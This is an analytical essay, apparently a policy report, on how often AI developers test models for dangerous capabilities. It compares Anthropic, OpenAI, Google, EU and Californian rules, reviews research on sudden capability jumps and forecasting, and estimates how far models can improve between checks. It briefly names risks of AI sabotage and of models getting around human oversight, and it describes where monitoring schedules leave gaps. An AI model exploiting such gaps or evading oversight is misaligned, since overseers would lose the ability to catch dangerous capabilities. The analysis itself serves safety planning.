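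Only the frequency of checks limits how much capability a model can gain undetected. A check produces a new result for a particular checkpoint, while a report gathers existing results, some of which may be months old. The frequency of one is a poor guide to the frequency of the other. A company could test a model every week and report twice a year, or report every three months and repeat the same test results each time.

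A Risk Report covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, which can lengthen the gap before a new model is covered. If a report covers models as of 1 January and comes out on 31 January, the next is due by the end of July, so a model released on 2 January may not appear in a Risk Report for almost seven months. However, if Anthropic considers that model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it has to publish a separate analysis when it releases the model.

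Models that only employees can use are the harder case because no public event marks their arrival. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment (an AI system with extensive access carrying out sabotage) or from automated research, and that those risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, not when the model gains the capability or employees begin to use it, and the policy sets no deadline for making the determination. The 30-day rule does not apply to an internal model whose only new danger lies in chemical or biological weapons.

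Each Risk Report must include evaluation results for every model it covers, which always includes any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research on the coverage date. In each report, Anthropic must also consider whether its decisions to start using such models between reports still appear reasonable. This gives the people making those decisions a reason to test a model before using it. But no check falls due for a model that is still in training and not yet in use, however much its effective compute grows.

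OpenAI's second framework document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains how the company meets its legal obligations under Californian and European rules. Under this framework, risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, so checks during training are allowed but not required. The firm commitment is to evaluate a model before deployment, as in the company's existing framework.

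A developer can do more than its rules require. OpenAI tested Astra during development, although its rules didn't require tests at set multiples of compute. But a rule without an interval gives no standard for judging whether OpenAI tested early enough.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a Code of Practice to show how they comply. Signatories agree to carry out full risk assessments at major points and lighter-touch evaluations in between, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. The lighter evaluations can be automated and need not meet the standards for a full assessment. A company may define its trigger points by criteria such as time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model, but must describe and justify its choice.

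A company could therefore satisfy the Code with a check at every 4×, but it could also choose a much looser trigger. OpenAI says that it "may from time to time" conduct lighter evaluations at trigger points such as the release of an updated model or any reason to believe that a model's risks may have materially changed. Neither example involves a quantity that a regulator could look up, and neither guarantees a check in the middle of a long training run.

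The Code does set a schedule for documents. Companies must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and they must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI applies this rule by deciding every six months whether an update is necessary. It will not consider one necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The first exception makes sense only if someone has recently checked the model's capabilities. OpenAI partly recognises this, and names further post-training as a reason to update a report early.

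California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and addresses models that only employees use. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their assessments when they decide to use a model extensively inside the company. This trigger is useful because it comes before public release.

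The law's only short interval is for reporting. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the office in writing. This requirement affects how soon the state learns of results, but developers still decide how often to make the assessments. A company that assesses its internal models once a year would have little new to report in most quarters.

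The table lists the main rules in order of date.

| Date | Rule | Effective compute | Calendar | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Check every 4×, including during training | Check every 3 months | None |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta version | Check at every increase above 2× | Monthly internal report | Major algorithmic breakthrough |
| May 2024 | Google, version 1.0 | Aim to check every 6× | Aim to check for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | None |
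| October 2024 | Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Full check at 4× | Full check after 6 months of accumulated improvements | Officer's decision |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | None | None | Before deployment; earlier if forecasts justify it |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Company may choose a figure for its trigger points | Model Report update every 6 months, with exceptions | Trigger points that the company defines |
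| September 2025 | Google, version 3.0 | None | None | First external deployment; later versions with material gains |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 | None | Summary of internal-use assessments every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | Decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, governance framework | None | Decision every 6 months on updating the Model Report | Before deployment; optional trigger points |
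| July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | None | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model; within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risk |

### The dispute over fixed intervals

Anthropic chose a longer interval because frequent checks can be poorly done. Its review of the first year supports this, finding that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such a check understates what the model can do, even if it is run four times a year instead of twice. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, but began tracking such gaps systematically.

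A longer interval also lets the model change more between checks. At the 9× a year in Anthropic's example, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 3 in six. Better elicitation reduces one source of error but the longer wait increases another, and Anthropic published no estimate of which effect was larger. It could also have hired more testers or slowed training while they worked, which would have taken money and time but improved the checks without giving the model longer to change.

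When OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that a company that treats safety requirements as boxes to tick can easily satisfy them without gaining any safety. A fixed multiple has this weakness because a company can comply by running a hurried test at the right time. A flexible rule has it too, since a company that wants to do the minimum will find "a material increase in performance" easier to dispute than 4×.

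OpenAI's argument is stronger against compute multiples than against intervals in general. If models improve without major training runs, that is a reason to use a different trigger and probably to check more often. OpenAI said its automated tests could support "more frequent testing". They also make a fixed schedule easier to keep than it was in 2023, so the company could have promised to run them monthly, for example, and kept the expert studies for major releases.

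As models approach a threshold, it can become harder to show that they haven't reached it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that doing so took more subjective assessment than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, regardless of test results. Once a developer can no longer rule out a threshold, running the same check more often adds little, and working on safeguards and a careful written argument may do more good. But there is usually a higher threshold, and the developer needs timely warning of that one too.

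Competition was another reason Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others with weaker protections went ahead, the world could end up less safe. It therefore separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. This argument concerns whether to stop when a check finds a danger. It doesn't justify checking less often, since a company that keeps training still needs to know what it has built.

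*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, judges the April 2026 update to be an improvement overall but objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. This objection applies especially to the timing of checks. When the trigger is a "material" gain, the company decides whether the gain was material, even though it would have to pay for the check and perhaps delay a product.

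Fixed numbers made it possible to tell when a check was late, an advantage the companies have not replaced. Anthropic could report missing a deadline by three days because its policy set a specific deadline. If a rule instead begins when the company "determines" something, a late determination doesn't show up as a missed deadline. A compute multiple is less useful to outsiders, who can't easily measure effective compute, but employees and auditors with access to the training records can measure it.

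A developer can use event triggers and still set a maximum interval. It could check at every release, major change of method and surprising result, and also promise to check before a stated multiple or number of months is exceeded. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came close to this design, with 4× and six-month limits and an officer who could order a check sooner. Both limits would still have to be small enough for the buffer, and that depends on how much a model can gain between checks.

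## How far capability can jump within one compute interval

A fourfold increase in pretraining compute lowers a model's average loss by a small amount that developers can predict well. But the same increase may raise the model's score on a particular task by only a point or two, or take it from almost nothing to a useful level. Someone setting a check interval therefore needs to know whether a 2×, 4× or 6× step in compute limits how much any one dangerous skill can grow. Developers can estimate that growth fairly well for a skill the model already has in part, but often can't for one it has not yet shown.

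### Smooth averages and sudden skills

A model can get much better at one skill while its loss barely changes, because loss is an average over many kinds of text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a day than for a season.

Three published results show how sharply capability can rise with model size. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, and every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% in every version below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. A family of Google models that wrote short programs improved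 very little over a hundredfold increase in size, up to 68 billion parameters. The share of programs that solved the problem then rose from 6% at that size to 13% at 138 billion.

Most of these steps are much larger than a check interval. The larger GPT-3 model used about 13 times as much training compute as the 13-billion version, and the Gopher comparison spans more than a fortyfold increase in size. Only the programming result, which came from roughly doubling model size, is comparable to a 2× or 4× interval. The success rate in that case rose by only seven points, but it more than doubled.

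*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of examples and the training compute at which each appeared, which varied between model families. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations and Google's LaMDA at about 10^23. A developer who used one family to predict where a dangerous ability would appear in the other could be wrong by a similar factor of about five, which is more than a 4× compute interval.

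Failing a task at one size also did not reliably predict failing it at the next. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google later got above-chance results from PaLM, a model of the same general design, by raising its training compute about tenfold.

### The metric objection

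Wei and colleagues noticed that scoring methods could hide gradual progress. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the loss on correct answers kept falling in small models whose scores stayed near chance. But the researchers could not use this to predict where the scores would rise sharply.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method creates most of the apparent jumps. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If a tester gives credit only when every token is right, and errors are independent, then

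accuracy ≈ p^L

Even if p rises smoothly with model size, accuracy on a long answer stays close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in capability come from the way outputs are scored. When GPT-3's arithmetic outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of all-or-nothing, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. With all-or-nothing scoring but many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. Two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases of emergence others had reported in BIG-Bench. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the right answer. "Emergent" abilities could also be produced in image models by choosing a harsh enough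 metric.

Large gaps between model sizes can also make steady gains look sudden. At the time, OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap.

The same arithmetic applies to a task with many steps. Suppose a model must complete 20 steps in a row, and one failure ruins the attempt. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it finishes 0.9^20, or 12%, of its attempts. If the success rate per step rises to 97%, it finishes 0.97^20, or 54%. The same improvement is a gain of seven points when scored by step and 42 points when scored by finished task.

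The steps in a real task are not independent. An agent may notice a mistake and go back, which raises its success rate, or one early misunderstanding may spoil every later step. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that independence fails even for the digits of a sum, though the formula still reproduced the general shape of the published results.

The 42-point gain is still real despite the objection. A capability threshold usually concerns the finished task, such as breaking into a protected network, and someone who completes 19 of the 20 steps has not broken in. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that the measure that matters for policy may itself be all-or-nothing.

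Testers can still use the objection to get an earlier warning, by scoring each step as well as the whole task. At 80% per step, the model in the example finishes just over 1% of its attempts, so a check with 50 attempts would more likely than not record no successes. The step scores would show that the model was already getting most steps right.

Later studies found that changing the metric does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, and found that accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice all began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues also found jumps under a continuous metric on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*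 (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported jumps, since researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during single training runs.

### Estimating the gain from a 2×, 4× or 6× step

For a skill that does grow smoothly, a planner can calculate what a step in compute is worth. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted this curve to benchmark scores:

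−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of answers the model gets right, C is its training compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. Scores on multiple-choice tests were first rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. The curve has the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' model of an answer with many tokens, but uses compute in place of model size.

Multiplying compute by K raises the old score to the power K^(−α). If α is 0.5, the score after a 4× step is the square root of the old score. A model at 1% goes to 10%, one at 25% goes to 50%, and one at 81% goes to 90%. A long interval is therefore most dangerous in the middle of the curve. The table gives the largest gain one step can produce anywhere on the curve.

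| Exponent α | Largest gain from 2× | Largest gain from 4× | Largest gain from 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 points | 13 points | 16 points |
| 0.5 | 13 points | 25 points | 32 points |
| 0.93 | 23 points | 44 points | 55 points |

The first two exponents are illustrations. The third fits GPT-3's addition scores of 8% and 80%, although two points aren't enough to confirm that the curve is right. With that exponent, one 4× step would have taken the model from 8% to 50%. In the 20-step example, the whole rise from 12% to 54% fits inside one 4× interval only if the exponent is similar, about 0.9.

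In this model, lengthening a task shifts its success curve to higher compute without making the curve steeper. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the number of steps quadruples the compute needed for the same success rate. So an AI that fails a long task but manages one half the length could manage the longer one after a single 4× compute interval.

### How well forecasts have worked

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. To test the curve, they fitted it to the smaller training budgets and predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for budgets up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. It was largest on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points. Because 6.7× is longer than a check interval of 4× or even 6×, these are reasonable figures for the error over one interval, provided that the developer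 keeps the same data and method.

These figures also describe skills that improve predictably. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy, but a new dangerous skill would start in that lower range.

A developer can also forecast from the early part of a single run. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the histories of other models' training runs. The network takes a model's scores from the first 20% of a run, along with its loss on individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%, a step of up to 5× in compute. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 points for a conventional S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the model's true future loss.

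Their network also produces a range for each forecast. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%, so they were only slightly too narrow. Conventional curves had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

Forecasting can also fail altogether on individual tasks even when the average error is only two points. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict scores from loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or suddenly rose sharply. Small changes in set-up could also affect the trend, since CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an irregular one in another's. Because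 scores on those 28 tasks do not follow a smooth curve, a planner cannot use one to get a meaningful error figure for a 4× step.

These forecasts are for a typical model, whereas a safety planner cares more about the best result achievable with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this upper boundary from about 7,000 models and checkpoints, fitting it to older models and testing it on newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models that fell within the boundary was within two percentage points of the expected share. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising, meaning that newer models got better results from the same pretraining compute. A planner who used an old boundary to forecast mathematics results after a 4× step in compute would therefore underestimate the best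 achievable result, and the error would grow with the age of the data.

### When the skill is still near zero

Forecasting is hardest when every model so far has failed, because scores of zero are consistent with almost any curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. A standard curve fitted to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100%, but it scored 12%.

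Forecasts can also be too low, which is worse for safety. In Delphi, a series of models trained at 12 levels of compute, every model trained with less than 10^22 operations solved between 0.5% and 2% of GSM8K problems. The largest model, trained with 10^23, solved 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the models up to 10^22 predicted a score 12 points lower. If that error grows evenly with the logarithm of compute, it is about seven points over a 4× step, or roughly a quarter of the largest model's score.

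The researchers make the test easier in a controlled way. They can show the model the first part of a worked solution, show it the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. Small models then score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers fitted one curve to compute and help together, then used it to predict scores without help. For Delphi, the stronger-model method predicted the largest model's score to within three points, using only models with a thousandth of its compute or less. Across several model families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

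This is the best published answer to the problem of zeros, but the tester needs a correct worked solution to every problem. Repeated training runs also helped a great deal. The average error for Delphi was 3.3 points with several runs at most levels of compute and 10.2 with just one. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try hints on safety tests, but they suggest that a hint in a hacking test could replay part of a successful attack and leave the model to finish it. That would suit expensive tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, which they estimate cost $3,000 to $5,000 per attempt.

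Snell and colleagues fine-tuned early checkpoints on the task itself. Fine-tuning makes a skill appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. By varying the amount of data, they could estimate how capable a model would have to be to show the skill without fine-tuning. They fitted this relationship to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that had not yet shown the skill, then compared the prediction with larger models that had.

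The method gave warning up to 4.3× ahead in compute on MMLU and 3.9× on GSM8K, but only 1.9× on CommonsenseQA and 2.3× on CoLA, a test of grammar. On the last two tasks, a developer checking after every 4× increase in compute could therefore find no sign of the skill at one check and have it appear well before the next. Forecasts reach much further once a skill is visible. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on a coding test from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its compute.

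Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.1 of the true loss at which the skill appeared. In the earlier worked example of effective compute, where the reducible loss was 0.50, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes slightly more than 4× the effective compute with the steepest published exponent and far more with the others. Most of their errors were much smaller, but a prediction that barely met this standard could be wrong by a whole interval.

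### Luck and timing in a single run

Two training runs with the same data, design and compute can also produce models with different skills, usually because the runs used different random seeds. The seed sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. The split remained when they used a continuous measure of error, so the choice of metric does not explain it.

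As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score both rose gradually. But a single series of models, with one run at each size, could jump suddenly from the failing group to the successful one. This helps to reconcile the two sides of the dispute.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model. They took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, randomised its last attention layer and output layer, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture that was 10% exam questions. Some runs scored almost nothing on MMLU because they never relearned how to answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, nearly every run scored about as well as guessing or better.

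The runs showed no such split in their loss on ordinary training text, so a developer who measured effective compute by loss would have judged all 80 about equally advanced, although only some had the skill. Near a transition like this one, a forecast over a 4× step can miss by 25 points or more because of the seed alone. The size of this effect in frontier training is unknown because nobody has repeated a frontier run 80 times, and a developer normally sees the result of only one seed.

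Testing checkpoints saved during training shows how fast a model can gain a skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints every 1,000 steps over a 143,000-step training run. The study used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds.

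When the skill appeared, it usually did so between two consecutive checkpoints. Halfway through the run, the 1,000 steps between checkpoints add only about 1.4% to the compute used so far. A 4× compute interval ending at the last checkpoint contains more than 100 of these gaps, and a 2× interval would still contain dozens, so the whole change could easily fall between two safety checks.

The researchers traced the jumps to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. They copied the attention patterns of 16 of the model's attention heads (the units that do this work) from the checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model had lacked only a small part of what it needed. The models were tiny, and each test required a single-token answer. A task such as planning a cyberattack depends on many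 skills that arrive at different times, which should make overall progress smoother, unless one missing skill is blocking all the rest.

The order in which models acquire skills is more predictable than the timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) followed nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models acquired skills in much the same order, and learned tasks that combine several skills after the skills themselves. A developer can therefore track the skills that a dangerous task requires and treat the appearance of the last one as a warning. But the order can't be used to estimate the error, in points, of a forecast over a 4× step in compute, because it doesn't show how much compute separates one skill from the next.

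Small tests can also make a model seem to jump when it has not. *ZGCM-1*, the study of 54 checkpoints from one pretraining run, warns that differences between neighbouring checkpoints on some benchmarks reflect sampling noise as much as real change, and it averages groups of five checkpoints to show the trend. On a 50-question test, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, more than three times the average forecasting error that Krajewski and colleagues reported for a step of up to 6.7×.

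### What a planner can work with

Suppose a model succeeds in 12% of attempts at a multi-step task, and a later version with twice the compute succeeds in 22%. Fitted to these two scores, the curve that Krajewski and colleagues used has an exponent of about 0.49 and gives a central estimate of 46% after a further 4× increase in compute.

The range around the forecast has to be wider than the average error. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, a range that holds 95% of outcomes extends about 2.5 times the average error in each direction. That is 5 points for an average error of 2.0, and 14 points for the 5.6 found on GSM8K. A multi-step task is more like GSM8K, so the planner should allow for anything from 32% to 60% and use the upper figure when setting the safety buffer.

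This assumes that the two earlier scores were accurate. If the model's true success rate was 9% when the check showed 12%, the central estimate rises from 46% to 55%. With 200 attempts, an error of that size is quite likely. Running more attempts at each check, or fitting the curve to more models or checkpoints, would therefore improve the forecast with little extra work.

Neither the estimate nor the range is reliable for tasks that depend on one skill the model still lacks, or for any task after a large change in training data or model design. Both are also unreliable for tasks on which every model so far has scored near zero, unless the developer has worked solutions to use as hints or data for fine-tuning. None of these forecasting studies measured skill at hacking or making biological weapons, and the models were much smaller than today's frontier models, so even the error figures for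 more predictable tasks may be too low for the skills that matter most.

When a forecast is unreliable, a planner should assume that the model could go from failing at a task to regularly succeeding within one interval. Checking after every 2× increase in compute instead of every 4× would reveal the new skill sooner, but it would not guarantee a smaller jump between checks.

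## How far capability can move in three or six months

A rule that requires a safety check every three or six months doesn't limit what a developer does to its models between checks. The developer might train a much larger model, or it might connect last year's model to better tools without changing the weights. To judge whether the interval is short enough, a planner needs to know how much capability inexpensive improvements such as better tools can add, and how fast the most capable models are advancing.

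### Gains that need no new pretraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that make a finished model more capable. Some teach the model to use a tool, such as a web browser. Others change the prompt, pick the best of many answers, or add scaffolding, which is software that splits a task into steps and passes information between copies of the model.

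Researchers had tried each technique on different tests, so Davidson and colleagues converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C.

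For example, OpenAI researchers had a 6-billion-parameter model write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and trained a second model, called a verifier, to choose among them. This combination outscored a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the verifier was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold. The table gives this estimate and five others.

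| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Agent scaffolding | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80× |
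| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

On the relevant tests, each of these techniques produced a larger gain than the 4× step at which Anthropic once required a check. Most needed so little extra training that outsiders could use them too.

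Some techniques improve results by using more compute when a model is run instead of when it is trained. A 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's model for programming contests, outperformed a 9-billion-parameter version when the smaller one had a million attempts at each problem and the larger one had a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. A company would rarely pay for a million attempts at a customer's question, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once might.

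The estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique looks best. The measure also breaks down when extra pretraining barely helps on a test, because then almost no amount of compute can match the technique. One calculation for Minerva, a Google mathematics model, gave a gain of 1.2 million×, and Davidson and colleagues treated estimates of that size as a sign that their formula had failed. Many gains are also narrow. Training a model to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900× when human judges chose the answers they preferred, but no gain on many standard language tests.

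Developers have since built most of these techniques into their ordinary models, so they can't get the same gains again. The figures are now more useful as a guide to how much a single unforeseen technique could improve one skill. The figures don't give a rate of improvement, because Davidson and colleagues did not measure how often new techniques arrive. They left that question to future research and noted that the answer would help in designing safety buffers.

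Safety checks scheduled by calendar also have to cover models that have finished training. If a developer checks a model in January and its engineers find a better scaffold in April, then by May the same weights can do more than the January result showed. Davidson and colleagues therefore advised developers to treat any measurement of a dangerous capability as a lower bound.

### The change that came with reasoning models

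In 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and compared how well each predicted the scores of the following six months.

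A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, was the best predictor on every index except WeirdML. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as steeply. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. It also could not attribute the change to a single cause, because developers had increased both reinforcement learning and thinking time over the same few months.

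Halving the interval between checks halves the capability gain from steady growth, but it doesn't make a sudden jump any smaller. Epoch AI reported both faster growth and a jump on its own scales and did not convert them into compute, so its results are not directly comparable with the 2023 estimates.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it may have missed a change. The measures that did accelerate cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Hacking is similar, since an attack either works or fails, so someone planning checks for hacking skills should assume the faster pace. Planning a biological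 weapon gives much slower feedback, and the evidence for a similar acceleration there is weaker.

### The pace of the most capable models

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown roughly exponentially. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce a sudden leap that year, but he saw faster progress without a very large jump. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, puts the doubling time at about three and a half months for recent models. The table converts these doubling times into growth between safety checks.

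| Period | Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 210 days | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| 2024 | 185 days | 1.4× | 2.0× |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| Recent models, as estimated in early 2026 | 3.5 months | 1.8× | 3.3× |

These growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the 2025 pace, a factor of 2.3 is more than five months of progress. A developer can therefore estimate with some confidence how much models will improve before the next check, but may still be unsure how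 close they already are to a threshold.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the evidence from these tasks on skills used in AI research and development (R&D), and its full title adds that these skills are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

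Epoch AI's index allows a similar estimate for general capability. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. That is roughly nine points every six months.

The effect of a nine-point gain depends on the skill. On ARC-AGI, a model needs about 13 points to go from 20% to 80%, so a gain of nine could take it from 28% to 72%. On WeirdML, the same increase takes 35 points, so nine would take a model from 41% to 59%. If progress were twice as fast, a model's ARC-AGI score could rise from 13% to 87% in the six months between two checks.

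### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that progress has become about twice as fast comes from inside one company, Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to a summary of their findings, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

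METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate was uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. In the main measurement, which used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

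The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR did not settle the question. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks were also approaching the maximum, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

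METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. Developers who schedule checks by raw compute would therefore have had no reason to check sooner, even though capability was growing faster. METR also found no bottleneck to progress, such as a shortage of computing power or data, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report. A planner who extrapolates from last year's pace may therefore still leave too long between checks.

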